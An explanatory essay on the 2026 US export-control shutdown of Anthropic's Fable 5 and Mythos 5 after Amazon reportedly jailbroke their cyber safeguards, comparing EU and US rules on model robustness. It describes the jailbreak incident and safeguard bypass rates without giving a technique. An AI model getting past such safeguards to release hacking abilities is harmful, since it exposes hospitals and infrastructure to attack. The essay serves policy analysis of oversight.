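The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In a statement hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

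Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. It doesn't specify how long the testing must last or how many attacks may succeed.

The European Commission released the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

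Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It divides a risk into tiers according to what a model can do, chooses safeguards for each tier, and explains to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for documenting these decisions. Its cyber tier covers models that can succeed half the time on attack problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The safeguards for that tier include identity checks, monitoring, bans, and "best-effort" refusal training and filters. The template is stricter about chemical and biological weapons, requiring the developer to verify before release that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't discover a universal jailbreak.

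That sentence is close to a pass mark, but METR wrote it and points out that the Code prescribes neither the tiers nor the safeguards in the template. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum attack budget. One company could comply with a residual jailbreak rate of 0.1 percent and another with 5 percent, if each justified its figure.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to reject such a justification. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect seven weeks after the American action against Fable 5, so the Commission could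 not have used them in that dispute.

### What American officials could do

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary scheme for advanced models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

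The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The classified threshold is based on what a model can do. The order doesn't specify how hard a model's safeguards should be to break, so it could cover a model with excellent safeguards or one with none.

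CAISI's tests are voluntary too. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on models that companies have never released. CAISI therefore has far more experience than most testers, but it has no power to act on a bad result.

California's SB 53 can hold a large developer to its own published framework, but doesn't set a level of robustness. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

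The government acted under export law. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

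| Power | What officials can compel | Robustness standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | Documents, access, repairs, withdrawal, fines | Developer proposes one and the Commission reviews it |
| June 2 executive order | Nothing, since developers volunteer their models | None, only a classified capability threshold |
| CAISI agreements | Nothing | None published |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and compliance with it | Whatever the developer promised |
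| Export controls | A licence before foreign nationals get access | None published |

### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, a week after the order and more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The framework for testing models under the order did not yet exist, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say officials had made clear the release would be the order's first test case.

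On Thursday, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon's intervention was surprising because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the administration had asked the company for feedback. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first.

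The White House asked the NSA to help review the findings. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that the agency replied that Fable 5's safeguards could indeed be stripped away. By Friday morning the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were discussing what to do.

The two sides describe the rest of Friday differently. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked. The person said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat.

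Axios' source says the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m., and Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., which left more than four hours to argue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials. They said that he asked for more time and information but didn't promise to withdraw the model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

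The order required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order was poorly suited to the problem. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, including the jailbreak, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access.

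### The government's reasons

Officials explained their decision mainly through anonymous briefings, so outsiders have to infer their reasoning. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. TechSpot reports that Mythos had already found thousands of real vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 271 new bugs in one version of the Firefox browser. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and the government thought the classifiers didn't do this well enough.

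The officials also believed they had strong evidence. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that is correct, the safeguards had failed to do what Anthropic built them to do. The officials had consulted the NSA, which employs some of the world's best hackers and has no commercial stake in Fable 5. A White House official told POLITICO that they felt they had "proof".

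Even a modest demonstration could have justified concern. Amazon's researchers had worked with the public model for only about two days, and their report covered only what they had tried, so the technique may have been capable of more. Someone planning an attack on a power company would have kept going. A successful attack on a hospital can't be undone, while Anthropic could turn a model back on after a few weeks offline, despite losing money and goodwill.

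Several officials cared at least as much about how Anthropic reacted. They had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down to fix a known weakness. One person familiar with the government's thinking told POLITICO that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing it as isolated". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who normally opposes regulation, also defended the decision. He thought the jailbreak was serious but should be easy to fix.

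The main piece of evidence missing in this case is the NSA's finding, which the government has not published. WIRED's sources say the NSA concluded that the safeguards could be stripped away, but elsewhere in the same report they refer to disabling "some" of them. The difference matters because testers can disable some of the safeguards on every leading model, while a technique that gave the public all of Mythos 5's hacking ability would have been an emergency.

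### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but denied that it justified a recall. On the evening of the shutdown, it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a leading model.

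For example, suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards in some minor way, and a million people each try once. They would find about ten jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic says that when it later compared Fable 5 with weaker models, Kimi K2.7 was among those that matched its results. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so a Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable 5 for this work. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade.

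Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter making a similar argument, though they had no access to the NSA's findings. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report considered the shutdown an overreaction.

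Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its comparison, which shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unusual. The government had a broader concern, and the comparison doesn't show how much more the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 than from a weaker model. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin, but the public has no independent test of that claim or of the NSA's.

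### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The legal basis for the order was also disputed. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

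But the order stretched both powers. The government had previously tried to control a model's weights, which someone can copy and carry away, but never the model itself. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite position on remote access to cloud software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access. The licence requirement applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

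An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order overturned, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it.

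### The talks and the terms of return

Talks at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, ended without agreement. CAISI's researchers attended, and Anthropic sent two senior security researchers to Washington. A person briefed on the meeting told WIRED that the department was willing to bring Fable 5 back, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Taken literally, that condition would require safeguards that nobody can bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

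Commerce relaxed the controls on the less restricted model first. On June 26 it allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention changes for Fable 5. This order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers. It also suggests that they were worried about who could use the model's abilities, which a developer can address by checking identities as well as by making jailbreaks harder.

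On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

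Other terms concerned Anthropic's future conduct. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, as reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

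Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and set aside computing power for government research. It says these commitments partly continue work it was already doing.

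### Which standard the model met

Nobody has published a standard that Fable 5 failed on June 12 and met on June 30. When the controls ended, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick mentioned an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not give its results. The statements from both sides suggest four possible standards.

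| Possible standard | Who seemed to apply it | June 12 | July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | Commerce, if its condition is taken literally | Not met | Not met |
| Known jailbreaks add nothing to existing tools | Anthropic | Met, by Anthropic's tests | Met, by Anthropic's tests |
| The reported technique no longer works | Both sides, in the repair they accepted | Not met | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
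| The company cooperates and responds quickly | Officials who briefed reporters | Not met, by their account | Commitments accepted |

The first standard can't explain the return. If 1 percent of attempts with the reported technique got through, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Even if that person learned little of use, the safeguards would have let something through. The government therefore accepted less than the condition WIRED's source described.

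The second can't explain the withdrawal, since Anthropic was already making the same argument on June 12. A combination of the last two fits the evidence best. Anthropic repaired the flaw and gave the government a larger role in its future releases. That may have been a reasonable bargain, but other companies couldn't use it as a measure of robustness.

CAISI's role is hard to interpret because the public knows its verdict only through Anthropic. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes the judgement to Anthropic. If the company reported it accurately, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that had just led to a national shutdown. CAISI and the NSA needn't have contradicted each other,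 because safeguards can be very hard to break in general and still have one weak spot, but only one agency's opinion seems to have mattered on June 12.

### What later releases had to show

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next major test. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI announced it would initially release the models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9.

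The government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a jailbreak that its developer called narrow. Testers had found no universal jailbreaks of the model. A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 went on general release, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards in every round of testing. OpenAI had worked to block them before launch.

Differences in capability might justify treating the two cases differently. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A less capable model can safely have weaker safeguards. OpenAI had also agreed to a limited release before the public launch, so officials had less reason to complain about its attitude. A developer comparing the two cases would still have learned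 very little about how robust its safeguards had to be.

The framework that was supposed to make the process repeatable hasn't helped outsiders. On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the capability threshold but not the framework itself. Forlini (2026) reported the next day that only companies invited to take part would learn the details.

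In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the government to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that hopes to release a powerful model can't prepare for the review, because only its largest competitors have read the rules.

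The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it, including whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. That question matters to AISI, which Anthropic refused to let test Mythos 5.1 before release. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework had anything to do with the refusal.

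OpenAI explained many of its own tests of Astra, which also came out in September, but again the public doesn't know whether the government set a condition for the safeguards. The known American requirements in 2026 therefore concern early access, limits on who may use a model at first, and cooperation after a problem. None specifies a success rate, a number of expert hours or a cost.

### Arguments for a veto without published criteria

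A government has some good reasons to keep its standard secret. If the NSA published the exact tasks it uses, foreign intelligence services would learn what it can detect and what it fears. Developers could also train their models to pass those tasks without making them much more robust, a problem that FAR.AI and other testers already face.

Speed is another reason to let officials use their judgement. A new kind of jailbreak can appear overnight, and officials can respond to it even if the rules cover only older attacks. They also represent the people a cyberattack would harm, while a developer earns money from keeping its model online.

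The threat of a veto can be useful even if officials seldom carry it out. Within three weeks, the government obtained promises of early access and quick reporting for Anthropic's future models. A person familiar with the affair told Axios that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House, and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Someone who wants strict control of dangerous models might welcome such a regime.

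### Arguments against it

A company can't design a product to meet a standard it doesn't know. If officials may reject any safeguard that somebody has bypassed, developers will guess what would satisfy them, and may base that guess more on staying on good terms with officials than on safety.

An unpublished standard also makes it hard to rule out political motives. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks insisted that the export controls had nothing to do with such disputes, and no public evidence shows otherwise. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that without formal tests or agreed thresholds, nobody can easily tell a safety decision from an attempt to punish a company. A published criterion would also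 have protected the government, which could have pointed to the result.

Judging a model by whether any bypass exists can discourage caution. In the library example, one chatbot refuses to discuss the last three chapters of a mystery, and another refuses only to name the murderer. A reader who persuades the first to discuss chapter 18 has jailbroken it. The second discusses chapter 18 with anyone who asks, so a reader can learn the same thing from it without a jailbreak. Fable 5 was like the first chatbot. Anthropic says other models found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without a bypass. A developer that feared another shutdown could reduce that risk by narrowing its safety margin, so that fewer harmless requests would count as jailbreaks if they got through.

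The veto may also change what companies do with the flaws they find. After June 2026, a company that finds a jailbreak in a rival's model has a reason to call the White House before the rival. Amazon's motives may have been proper, but other companies might make such calls for improper reasons. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

Abrupt withdrawals hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. In their open letter, the experts complained that the shutdown had taken the best models away from people who protect computer systems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to build European alternatives. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that suddenly removing the best American models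 from all foreign use undermined the administration's own programme to promote AI exports.

### What a statute could change

Critics with very different politics object to how the government now makes these decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order establishes involuntary preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Lutnick himself wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after an order that disclaimed any power to require approval.

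Another article in Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress or an existing statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without that authority. A licensing law might also have to satisfy the First Amendment. If courts treat a model's software or answers as protected speech, the government would probably have to set clear standards, decide quickly, allow review by a judge and justify each refusal.

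Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Its position is partly self-interested, since such a process would have made the June shutdown harder. A company would also want this process if it expected to meet a reasonable standard and feared an arbitrary one.

EU law sets out a procedure without giving a number for how much robustness is enough. An independent scientific panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert about a model. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, discuss the findings with the company, and make the company's promises legally binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fines. In Washington, the alert was a telephone call from an investor, and Anthropic says it received no written account of the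 threat before it had to shut the models down.

American law could set out publicly the kind of attacker a model must resist, the attack budget and the consequences of failing, while keeping the test questions secret. Officials could show the evidence to a few people at the company who have security clearances. Just Security suggests that, even without new legislation, the Commerce Department could issue public guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. Mayer Brown points to an existing export category that the department could use to publish the technical features that concern it.

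The best argument against waiting for a statute is that attackers move faster than legislatures. Companies with large legal departments would also have the most influence over the wording, and a threshold set by Congress might be hard to change. The EU Code's drafters anticipated part of this problem and wanted the Code to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. A statute could similarly let officials suspend a model immediately based on a classified finding, if the suspension expired after a week or two unless they convinced a judge to extend it. Under such a rule, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on June 12, but to keep it offline until the end of the month, it would have had to show a court what the NSA had found.
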